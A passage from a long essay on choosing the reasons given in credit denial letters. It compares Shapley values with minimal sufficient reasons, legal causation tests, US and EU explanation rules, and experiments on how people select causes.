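| Causal version of SHAP, with the failed check as a third input | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| Urbaniak and colleagues' method | 0.263 | 0.199 |

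Both versions of SHAP rank Alice's credit first. Adding a column for the failed check doesn't help her, and it makes the scores impossible to calculate for Bob, who failed his check. The calculation needs the bank's decision about someone with good credit who failed a credit check, and no such person can exist.

The method in the last row averages over different choices of which steps to hold fixed. It gives Alice's sex the highest score, but her credit still scores three quarters as much. Most of her credit's score comes from cases in which the bank never checks it, because the method also counts what happens when her sex and her credit change together. If the bank's records show that no check took place, the yes-or-no verdict that her credit wasn't a reason seems better for a letter. Exact verdicts take a long time to compute in large models, and in one test the search hit its one-hour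 limit at about 17 variables. A lender with three or four stages wouldn't have this problem.

The order of steps does not always matter. A program that applies the either-rule may check the balances first and stop if they are high. A programmer could swap the two inputs without changing anything outside the code, so their order is a weak reason to cite one over the other in a letter. On a scorecard, all the inputs contribute points before the lender compares the total with its cutoff, so none of them settles the outcome before the others.

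Order matters more when it determines what the lender finds out. Suppose the lender first checks balances in its own records and buys a credit report only for applicants who pass. It turns down the applicant with high balances without learning that her history is short, so "high balances" is the only accurate reason it can give. If she then pays off her cards and reapplies, the lender will buy the report and turn her down for her short history.

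## Minimal sufficient reasons for a model's output

Shapley values and degrees of responsibility give every factor a number. Researchers who use formal logic look instead for a set of facts about the applicant that was enough by itself for the denial.

A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. In symbols, a set S is sufficient if:

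for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

Here f is the model, v is the applicant's file, and x is any file the model could receive. The set is a minimal sufficient reason if the guarantee would no longer hold after removing any one of its inputs.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, defined the idea under the name "prime implicant explanation". In one of their examples, a program decides whether to admit students on the basis of four facts. It turns down a student with a poor entrance exam and poor grades, and those two facts are the only minimal sufficient reason. The other two could have been different without helping. As *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes, the same thing also goes by the names "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation". (The NESS test in law rests on a similar idea.)

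The counterpart is a minimal change, a smallest set of inputs that could flip the output if they took other values. A set C could flip it if:

there is an x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

The mixed rule denies applicants who have both high balances (U) and a short history (H), or a missed payment (D). For an applicant with all three, we can check every set of inputs:

| Set | Does fixing it guarantee the denial? | Could changing it lead to approval? |
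|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| U | No | No |
| H | No | No |
| D | Yes | No |
| U, H | Yes | No |
| D, U | Yes | Yes |
| D, H | Yes | Yes |
| D, U, H | Yes | Yes |

The minimal sufficient reasons are {D} and {U, H}, because every other set that guarantees the denial contains one of them. The minimal changes are {D, U} and {D, H}.

These definitions also resolve a case that was difficult for causal relevance. An applicant with high balances, a long history and a missed payment has only one minimal sufficient reason, {D}. Her balances aren't part of it, even though balances can affect the outcome for other applicants under the same rule.

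### From reasons to changes and back

The full set of minimal sufficient reasons determines all the minimal changes. To get the loan, the applicant must change at least one feature in every reason for the denial, since any reason left intact is enough for the model to deny her. The reasons are {D} and {U, H}, so she must clear the missed payment and fix either her balances or her history. The minimal changes are therefore {D, U} and {D, H}.

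Conversely, a sufficient reason must include at least one input from every minimal change. If it included neither D nor U, for example, the applicant could change both and get the loan. D is in both minimal changes, so D alone is a sufficient reason. A reason without D needs U from one change and H from the other.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, trace this relation to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. The relation is useful because changes are often easier to find than reasons. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) finds that, compared with finding a change, finding a sufficient reason takes more calls to a logic solver, a program that checks whether any combination of values meets a set of conditions. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*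 (2023), finding the changes first and using them to work out the shortest reasons is often faster than searching for those reasons directly.

### Freeing one input at a time

A simple procedure finds one minimal sufficient reason:

1. Fix every input at the applicant's value.
2. Free one input, so that it can take any value.
3. Check whether the output could now change, given everything that is free. If it could, fix the input again for good. Otherwise, leave it free.
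4. Do the same for each remaining input. The inputs still fixed at the end are the reason.

No input needs to be tested twice, because if freeing it could change the output while most of the others were fixed, freeing it later, when fewer are fixed, could still change the output.

Suppose we test D first under the mixed rule. With U and H fixed, the lender still denies the loan, so D stays free. Freeing either U or H could then lead to approval, so we keep both, and the reason is {U, H}. If we test U first, the missed payment still guarantees the denial, so U stays free. Whichever of the other two we test next, we keep D and free H, and the reason is {D}. Of the six possible orders, the two that start with D give {U, H} and the other four give {D}.

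The procedure tends to drop whatever it tests early. A lender that wanted to keep a factor out of its letters could test that factor first. It could also help applicants by leaving the facts they can change until last. The printed reasons would be correct with either order, so the lender has to choose one on other grounds.

### How many reasons, and how hard to find

Listing every sufficient reason would avoid having to choose among them, but there may be far too many. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes an image with 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for its classification. The model was a decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests and is supposed to be easy to understand.

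An output can have a very large number of minimal sufficient reasons, because each reason includes at least one input from every minimal change. For example, ten minimal changes of three inputs each, with no inputs in common, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 reasons of ten inputs each.

Scorecards can also produce many reasons. Suppose a lender asks ten questions, each worth 0 or 10 points, and an applicant needs 75 points to pass.

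| Questions with no points | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, with three inputs | 3, with one input each |
| 5 | 10, with three inputs each | 10, with three inputs each |
| 10 | 120, with three inputs each | 45, with eight inputs each |

A weaker application gives the lender more sufficient reasons to choose from, and each is just as short. An applicant who scored no points might get a letter listing three problems when she has eight to fix.

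The time needed to find one reason depends mostly on step 3. The check is fast for a decision tree. For a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) uses a logic solver. The number of solver calls needed to find one minimal reason is proportional to the number of inputs. Finding the *shortest* one belongs to a much harder class of problems, as Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva point out in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018).

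This can still be practical for a lender. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) reports running times of at most about 2.3 minutes for forests of 100 trees with up to 64 inputs. Its method also widens the fixed values into ranges, so a reason could be a balance above 80% of the limit instead of a balance of exactly $4,212.

### Weaker guarantees

For more complex models, checking every conceivable file may be too slow, and the reasons may be too long to read. One remedy is to require only that the output stay the same with high probability, say 90%, when the free inputs vary as they do in the population. The explanation tool Anchors looks for rules of this kind.

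This change makes the reasons depend on what is normal. Under the both-rule, only {U, H} guarantees a denial. But 90% of the 21-year-olds have short histories, so among them, holding only high balances fixed leads to denial 90% of the time. The short history therefore drops out of the reason, much as oxygen drops out of explanations of fires. Among all applicants, holding high balances fixed leads to denial only 10% of the time, and holding a short history fixed only 40%, so both stay in. A common outcome may need no reason. For example, the both-rule approves 96% of applicants, so the empty set meets the 90% standard for any approval.

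As another remedy, *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) checks only a sample of files instead of every possible one. This is fast, but the guarantee holds only for the sample. If nobody else in the sample has a person's income, that income counts as a sufficient reason by itself, whatever the model does with it, much as unique values distort conditional Shapley values. The paper reduces this problem by letting users treat similar values as equal.

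### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and his colleagues have used minimal sufficient reasons to criticize Shapley values. They call an input irrelevant to a decision if it is in none of the minimal sufficient reasons, which means it is also in none of the minimal sets of inputs that could be changed to alter the decision. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed that irrelevant inputs can have nonzero Shapley values and that relevant inputs can have Shapley values of zero.

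Létoffé and colleagues illustrate both failures with a model that has two inputs:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the first guarantees the output of 1 and the second makes no difference to it. But if all four input combinations are equally likely in the baseline, the first input scores 0 and the second scores 0.25.

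The first input's score is zero because its positive and negative scores cancel, which also explains the low average score for the hour of the day in the bicycle model. The first input scores +0.5 when compared with a case where both inputs are 0, and −0.5 when compared with a case where only the second is 1. The second input gets its whole score from the first of these comparisons, because it affects the output when the first input is 0.

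Because this model could seem contrived, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), by the same critics, examines two published decision trees. At least one irrelevant input had a higher score than a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases for one tree and 82 of 486 for the other. For five more models built from public datasets, the proportion ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

These counts ignore whether a score is positive or negative, which makes the problem look worse than it would be for a lender. In one of the trees, which makes a medical diagnosis, the absence of petechiae (small spots on the skin) was irrelevant for one patient but scored −0.14, while two relevant inputs scored only 0.04. For another patient, the presence of petechiae was enough to guarantee the same output. Their absence can only have made that output less likely, so a negative score seems right. A lender listing what counted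 against an applicant would leave out a factor with a negative score.

A more basic objection is that the two methods measure different things. Sufficient reasons identify the inputs that were enough for this output, while Shapley values divide the difference between this output and a baseline among the inputs. The critics reply that they can't see what the scores could mean if an input that contributes nothing to the prediction can get the largest one. They also quote an assurance in an influential 2010 paper that a feature with "no influence" on the prediction would score zero.

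That promise is ambiguous. In the two-input model, the second input has no influence on the output when the first is 1 but a large influence otherwise, and the Shapley value counts both situations. The critics are right, though, that a reader who sees a high score will probably assume the input mattered in the case at hand.

The same thing can happen in lending, as with the applicant who has high balances, a long history and a missed payment. Her balances get a Shapley value of up to 0.02 under the mixed rule when the baseline is all applicants, because they would have led to a denial if combined with another applicant's short history. Their value is zero when the baseline is an applicant with no marks.

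Some researchers defend SHAP by pointing to the discoveries it has contributed to. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigor. Others accept that there is a problem, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes several measures derived from the Shapley value as solutions.

### Corrected scores

The critics' own solution keeps Shapley's formula but changes what it averages. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, argue that the fault lies in using the model's expected output. The corrected version uses:

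v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise

An input now gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. An irrelevant input never does this, so it always scores zero. Shapley and Martin Shubik used a similar function in 1954 to measure the power of voters on a committee, in which a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

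For many credit rules, this correction amounts to choosing a particular baseline. Suppose every input has a best value, and moving toward it never hurts an applicant. Then a set of facts guarantees a denial exactly when the lender would still deny her with the best value of every other input. The ordinary Shapley calculation applies the same test when the baseline has the best value of every input, so the two scores are identical for a yes-or-no decision. A lender that instead uses a percentile such as the median as the baseline, as Nair and colleagues prefer, may give weight to irrelevant inputs.

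Marques-Silva and colleagues also compared their software, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets. They scored the similarity between the two tools' lists of top five inputs from 0 to 1, giving the highest ranks the most weight. Average similarity was 0.84 for a dataset with 4 inputs, 0.05 for one with 85, and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests. But they treated their own scores as the correct ones, so the comparison doesn't show which ranking would serve a reader better.

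### What people would still have to choose

Like people's explanations, a minimal sufficient reason leaves out a lot, but it ignores normality. Under the both-rule, the only such reason is {U, H}, which does not favor the short history. Under the either-rule, {U} and {H} are equally good reasons.

We could add frequencies afterward with Woodward's procedure for the urn games, which picks the most probable reason and then the least probable fact within it. This selects the short history under the both-rule and the high balances under the either-rule, as people tend to do. Under the mixed rule, it selects the missed payment if more than 4% of applicants have one, and the short history otherwise. Selecting the short history there looks wrong, since a missed payment that is both rare and a broken agreement should stand out even more. Woodward's procedure also failed in one of the urn studies,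 so it is at best a rough guide.

Urbaniak and colleagues allow for normality differently, with scores that can give more weight to ordinary circumstances than to freakish ones. In their example, one person drops a lit match next to a fuel pump. Another drops one two hundred feet away, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which then runs to the gas station. Both matches start a fire, but the weights can make the second person less responsible. A minimal sufficient reason has no such weights, because it must guarantee the model's output, and even one very unlikely exception breaks that guarantee.

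The exception may even be impossible. Suppose a lender denies applicants who have no credit file and no record of a repaid loan. Nobody without a file has such a record, but the definition still considers applicants who have the record without the file, so the minimal sufficient reason lists both facts. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) changes the definition to exclude impossible combinations, which gives shorter reasons. Here, the reason would be just "no credit file". However, someone has to specify which combinations are impossible, and a combination that is merely rare in the lender's data may describe the next applicant.

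## Legal tests of causation as rules for choosing reasons

Courts also have to pick out causes, because people usually owe compensation only for harm they caused. According to Simester's *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (2017), most legal academics divide this task into two steps. A court first establishes which factors contributed to the harm, usually with the but-for test. It then decides which of them were "proximate", or closely enough connected to the harm to count in law. The first step roughly corresponds to judging that lightning and oxygen both mattered to a fire, and the second to selecting the lightning.

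### Tests for the first step

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in the 1980s, partly for cases where the but-for test fails. A factor passes if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that factor.

| Rule and applicant | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|
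| Both-rule: high balances, short history | Both | Both |
| Either-rule: high balances, short history | Neither | Both |
| Mixed rule: high balances, short history, missed payment | None | All three |
| Mixed rule: high balances, long history, missed payment | Missed payment | Missed payment |

Under the either-rule, each factor forms a sufficient set by itself. The facts in the applicant's file that pass the NESS test are those that appear in at least one minimal sufficient reason.

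NESS is meant to settle a question of fact, but people's answers to such questions can depend on which possibilities they take seriously. Suppose a fielder catches a ball flying toward a window. If a brick wall stood between her and the window, we hesitate to say that her catch saved the window. If a second fielder stood there instead and would certainly have caught the ball, we are more willing to say so, although the window was equally safe. In *Actual Causation*, Fischer (2021) argues that principled legal tests are unlikely to overcome this kind of sensitivity to context.

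Some American courts use a looser test and ask whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A Minnesota court used it in a well-known 1920 case, in which a fire started by a railroad may have merged with another fire before burning the plaintiff's property. The but-for test could have excused the railroad if the other fire was big enough to do the damage alone. In 1991, California's highest court rejected the state's but-for jury instruction in favor of the substantial factor test. Jurors there now ask whether a reasonable person would consider that the factor contributed to the harm, and they disregard remote or trivial factors.

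A larger contribution does not always have a larger effect on the outcome. Suppose a lender deducts 30 points for high balances, 20 for a short credit history and 2 for recent inquiries, and an applicant loses all 52.

| The lender denies anyone who loses at least | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|
| 51 points | All three | All three |
| 40 points | Balances, history | Balances, history |
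| 25 points | Balances | Balances |
| 20 points | None | Balances, history |

Two points out of 52 look trivial, so a juror using the substantial-factor test might ignore the inquiries in every row. But in the top row, the applicant would have got the loan without them. The test doesn't specify whether "substantial" refers to the size of the deduction or to the difference it made. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, later dropped the test because it had proved confusing.

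English criminal law also ignores trivial contributions. Simester imagines a doctor who takes a blood sample from a dying stabbing victim, which hastens his death by a minute. The law would normally treat her contribution as insignificant. But if she took the blood to make him die before midnight, so that she would inherit a fortune, we would be less willing to overlook it. Simester concludes that she is a cause of death in both versions, and that the threshold for a significant contribution reflects a judgment about what the law should punish.

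### How proximate cause shortens the list

The but-for test counts far too many things as causes. A murderer's grandmother made the murder possible by giving birth to his father, but, as Simester points out, we should deny that she caused it. The NESS test has the same problem, because her giving birth is also a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the loan case, the causes under both tests can include the bank's cutoff score, the applicant's decision to apply and the repayment records of strangers.

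Courts use proximate cause to narrow the list of but-for causes. They consider whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the conduct and whether something else intervened, such as another person's voluntary act. Suppose a credit bureau puts a stranger's missed payment in the applicant's file, and a lender using the mixed rule turns her down for it. The stranger's failure to pay, the bureau's mistake and the lender's choice of rule are all but-for causes of the denial. The bureau's mistake is the best candidate for a proximate cause, since losing a loan is the sort of harm that makes a careless mix-up wrong. If she then takes the bus because she can't buy a car, and a falling sign hits her at the bus stop, the mistake is a but-for cause of her injury but not a plausible proximate cause.

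*Proximate Cause Decoded* argues that proximate cause is more regular than its critics suppose. It treats it as two doctrines, one for cases with multiple causes and one for cases with multiple risks, and claims that sorting cases this way reliably predicts how courts decide them.

Courts sometimes bring fault into the definition of cause. Simester describes a British case from 2013 in which an uninsured man was driving safely when a car on the wrong side of the road hit him. The other driver died, and prosecutors charged the uninsured man with causing death by driving while uninsured. The Supreme Court held that he would count as having caused the death only if there was some fault in his driving. Simester rejects this because he thinks there is a natural form of causation that doesn't depend on fault.

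If judges call something a cause only when they already want to hold someone liable, causation can't be a reason for the liability. Legal formalists avoid this problem by treating proximate cause as the ordinary concept of cause, and therefore as objective. Legal realists think that when judges rule on proximate cause, they are really deciding who should be responsible.

Knobe and Shapiro argue in *Proximate Cause Explained* that experiments on causal judgment make it possible to combine the two views. Courts can use the ordinary concept of causation, as the formalists believed, and still respond to norms, as the realists believed, because norms affect how people ordinarily judge causes. The rule the professor broke affected participants' judgment that he caused the missing pens, even though they weren't deciding a lawsuit. On this view, a jury asked to name the proximate cause of a denial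 under the both-rule would probably lean toward the short history because it is rarer.

*Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence* argues that the public's understanding of a legal concept isn't the one that matters, because law is an artificial and highly technical system. This is a good objection to inferring the law's content directly from surveys. But jurors in American trials often decide whether a cause was proximate, so ordinary judgments can affect verdicts even where they don't define the doctrine.

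Even if Knobe and Shapiro describe courts correctly, it doesn't follow that courts should work this way. In Güver and Kneer's experiments, people rated a character named Mark as more of a cause of a fire when he had failed to wear a green cap. Jurors who relied on their ordinary sense of cause could make the same mistake.

### Several causes in discrimination law

In discrimination cases, an employer that fired a woman partly because of her sex could benefit if the court named something else as "the" cause. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the United States Supreme Court ruled out this defense under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. Three employers had allegedly fired workers for being gay or transgender. The Court applied the but-for test and stressed that an event can have several but-for causes. If a car crash happens after one driver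 runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, both failures may be but-for causes. A dismissal can therefore violate Title VII even if sex was only one of its but-for causes.

The same reasoning would apply to a bank that lends to men with high balances but not to women with high balances. A denied woman's sex and her balances are both but-for causes, regardless of how common either factor is. In contrast, the Shapley scores for the moving company's men-only rule changed with the proportion of men among the applicants.

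The but-for test still fails when a forbidden reason and a lawful one would each have been enough for the decision, as with Alice, who would have been turned down for either her sex or her bad credit. In 1991 Congress addressed this problem for Title VII by allowing workers to prove that sex, race or another protected trait was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if there were others. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway has still violated the law, but the court can't award damages or order it to hire the worker.

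Not every statute has such a provision. In another 2020 case, brought against Comcast, the Supreme Court required but-for causation under an older law against race discrimination in contracts, which can include loans. On a literal reading, a bank that rejected every Black applicant and everyone with bad credit could defend itself against a Black applicant with bad credit by arguing that it would have rejected the applicant for bad credit anyway. The but-for test can therefore miss even open discrimination when either of two reasons would have been enough for the rejection.

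### What "principal reasons" leaves open

United States credit law doesn't name any of these tests. The "principal reasons" in a credit denial letter must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor Regulation B, which implements it, defines "principal".

The requirement about factors actually considered works much like what Simester calls direct causation, which traces a result back through the process that produced it. He compares two English stabbing cases. In one, the victim received bad medical treatment but was still losing blood from the wound when he died, so the stabbing was a direct cause of death. In the other, the wound had largely healed and the wrong treatment killed the victim, so the stabbing was not a direct cause.

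The CFPB's commentary traces credit decisions in a similar way when a lender combines a scoring system with a review by a person:

- If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score.
- If she passes that stage and an officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used the same facts.
- If her score falls in a gray area and the officer then denies the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

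The commentary also requires a lender to disclose any factor that triggered an automatic denial, such as a bankruptcy. Suppose the lender with the mixed rule automatically denies anyone with a missed payment before looking at the rest of the file. The lender must then disclose the missed payment to an applicant who has all three marks against her.

A lender may, however, choose its own method of selecting reasons from the factors it scored, provided that the results are substantially similar to those of one of two accepted methods. Both rank factors by how far the applicant's score falls below an average, so they resemble the substantial-factor test more than the but-for test. In the scorecard example, the two-point deduction for inquiries would probably rank last even if removing it would have got her the loan.

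A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, can entitle the same applicant to a list of the "key factors" that lowered her credit score. The law requires the factors to be listed in order of importance, "based on their effect on the credit score", but the size of each effect depends on the comparison used to measure it. The list can't replace the reasons for the denial, because the score may be only part of the lender's decision.

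### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars, or policy statements, about how these duties apply to algorithms. In the first, from 2022, it established that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to understand. In the second, released in 2023, the CFPB (2024) explained how specific the reasons should be. If an algorithm denies an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable, even if the lender believes a person's profession predicts income. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

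These examples reflect something like proportionality. "Purchasing history" covers many purchases that would have made no difference, and "insufficient projected income" names a different variable from the one the model used.

Neither circular is in force in December 2026. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, and the consumer law organization NCLC notes that it didn't question the content of any of them in the withdrawal notice. The circulars never created duties of their own, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have the agency's statement of how it would apply that duty to complex models.

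The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), lists three principal changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a denial. One removes the provisions supporting claims against practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. The stated reasons may now matter more as evidence, since an applicant who suspects discrimination has fewer other ways to challenge a lender under the regulation.

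### European rights to an explanation

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

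The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

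The suggestion about changes in the data is close to the but-for test and has the same weakness if the company changes one input at a time. Under the either-rule, the applicant would learn only that neither change alone would have helped, so the company would have to report the effect of changing both together. The Court didn't specify which changes to test or report, and with dozens of inputs there are too many combinations to list.

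*Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act adds another right. It covers people affected by certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't define "main" or specify a method for finding these elements. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so whether it applies can depend on what data protection law provides.

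It isn't clear whether a loan applicant can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force first, on July 27 according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for systems in areas such as lending. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date may not have moved. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a credit-scoring system as high-risk, and without them it is hard to say which systems Article 86 covers. Applicants can't count on the right before December 2027, though a cautious lender would prepare to answer their requests now.

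### State laws that start in January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed its replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains a causal test. The bill applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" an important decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An output can affect the outcome by scoring or ranking people, or by meaningfully changing how the decision is made. This definition therefore seems broader than the but-for test. If a loan officer relied on a model's score but would have denied the loan without it, the score might still count as a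 material influence.

If a company turns someone down, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The statute leaves the details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by January 1. An August draft of those rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require companies to give the principal reasons "with specificity". Under the draft, "internal standards or policies" would be too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough.

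If a principal reason was an inference about the person, the company would also have to identify the inference and the data behind it. For example, an employer that rejected someone because of her inferred socioeconomic status would have to disclose that it had inferred this from her employment history and location. This would prevent a company from naming only the inference or only the data, whichever sounds better. The draft's provisions on principal reasons give examples of acceptable wording, but no formula for deciding which reasons are principal.

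The department revised the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the revised rules presume material influence more readily than the statute allows, and asked for at least a year to comply. Lenders may have less to change than other companies, because a federal denial notice also satisfies the Colorado law if it contains what that law requires.

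California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, so they don't cover a decision if a human reviewer understands the output, analyzes it and can overrule it. People covered by the rules can ask how the system processed their information, including its parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. An applicant could receive all of this information without learning which factor mattered most.

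An older Colorado rule avoids selection almost entirely. Under the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Adverse Action and Disclosure to the Employee*, an employer that relies "in whole or in part" on credit information to take adverse action against a worker or job applicant must disclose the particular information it relied on. The employer doesn't have to decide which item was the principal one. This is practical when a manager has looked at two or three entries in a credit report, but a model that uses hundreds of inputs relies on all of them in part.

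## How many reasons to give, and what cutting the list does

A lender that listed every input its model relied on would overwhelm the applicant, so it has to limit the number of reasons it gives. United States regulators suggest giving no more than four.

### Where the number four comes from

In its commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". If a lender combines a score with an officer's review, the advice is four reasons in total, not four from each stage. But a lender with a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, so if there were five, it has to list all five.

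The Fair Credit Reporting Act does set a cap. A lender that discloses the credit score it used must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required these factors in denial letters, and the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011) revised the sample letters to match. One letter can therefore contain four reasons for the denial followed by five key factors, which is hard to reconcile with the advice that a fifth reason wouldn't help.

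The CFPB cites no study to support the number four, which looks like a rule of thumb. Later research gives some support to short explanations in general. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which longer explanations slowed down the 100 participants and left them less satisfied. But people can still understand more from a longer explanation, even if it slows them down and satisfies them less.

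Evidence on whether explanations improve understanding is mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some kinds of explanation helped people predict what a model would do, while others made no difference or were associated with worse predictions. Explanations can also make people rely more on an AI system whether or not it is right. None of this research compares giving four reasons with giving three or eight in a credit denial.

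Many researchers simply pick a number of reasons to give, as lenders do. Rossberg and colleagues gave each of their models five inputs, partly to keep the explanations short. They had to drop a question about whether an explanation included only the most relevant variables, because participants had never seen the full set and couldn't judge. An applicant reading a denial letter can't judge this either, for the same reason.

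### When people can name several causes

In most experiments on causal selection, participants judge one cause at a time, so the results can't show how many causes people would like to hear about. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) asked about combinations of causes. Their first experiment reused Quillien and Lucas's game, in which a player draws a ball from each of three urns and needs at least two colored balls to win. A colored ball was unlikely from one urn, moderately likely from another, and likely from the third. The player drew a colored ball from all three. The 356 participants rated the extent to which he won because of each ball, each pair, and all three together.

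Participants again rated the ball from the middling urn highest among the single causes, and their ratings of the other two did not differ significantly. Among the pairs, they rated the middling and likely balls together above both others. Averaging the ratings of each pair's members would not predict this, because the two pairs containing the middling ball would then be rated equally. The result makes sense if participants treated the pair as a single candidate, because 95% of all winning games include those two balls.

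Participants also tended to prefer pairs to single causes. But the second experiment in *Plural causes* is evidence that more reasons are not always better. In its game, two urns held purple balls and two held yellow ones, and a player won with two purple balls or two yellow balls. The 311 participants each made 36 ratings about four rounds of the game, on a scale from 1 to 9.

In one round, the player drew all four colored balls, so he won twice over. Explanations that named two balls of the same color received an average rating of 7.02, compared with 4.90 for those that named one of each color. In another round, he drew both purple balls and only one yellow ball. Of the 311 participants, 260 gave the highest possible rating to the explanation that named the two purple balls. Adding the yellow ball, which didn't contribute to the win, lowered the rating of any explanation.

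The mixed rule also has two routes to denial. A missed payment is enough by itself, and so are high balances combined with a short history. If an applicant has all three marks against her and the lender prints only two reasons, chosen by Shapley value, it would have to list the missed payment and either her high balances or her short history, leaving the second route incomplete. If the urn results carry over, people would find that a poor explanation. It would still be good advice, because changing those two facts would get her the loan.

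The results were different when the player lost. After he drew four white balls, participants rated groups of three draws higher on average (7.37) than pairs (6.25). Whether a pair was of one color no longer mattered much. Two white balls, one of each color, would have been enough to make him lose, so the third was redundant. Konuk and colleagues suggest that people treat losing as drawing no colored balls at all, much as "the boys didn't do their homework" suggests that none of them did. When the researchers built this into the correlation model, its fit to the ratings for that round rose from −0.38 to 0.82.

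A denied applicant, like a losing player, has failed to get something, so she may prefer a longer list of reasons than someone explaining a success would. This is a guess based on a game with four urns. The losing rounds were exploratory, and participants rated lists the researchers wrote instead of choosing the length themselves.

### What readers infer from the reasons they get

A reader can learn more from an explanation that names a cause than that the cause contributed. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg) gives the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She is good at one subject and bad at the other. If she says she got in because she passed anatomy, her flatmate will probably guess that anatomy was her bad subject.

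Kirfel and colleagues tested this with animations of balls passing blockers and of two employees setting off a motion detector. In the first experiment, 154 participants knew whether the outcome had needed both causes and which cause another person had picked as the explanation. They guessed whether that cause was the normal or the abnormal one, on a scale from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal). The average was 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough.

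The second experiment reversed the problem: 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to work out the rule. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that the outcome had needed both causes, they averaged 74 when Ben named the abnormal cause and 27 when he named the normal one.

These guesses were close to what probability theory recommends. When participants chose explanations themselves, 87% picked the abnormal cause if both were needed and 33% did so if either was enough. If the two rules are equally likely beforehand, the chance that both causes were needed, given that Ben named the abnormal one, is:

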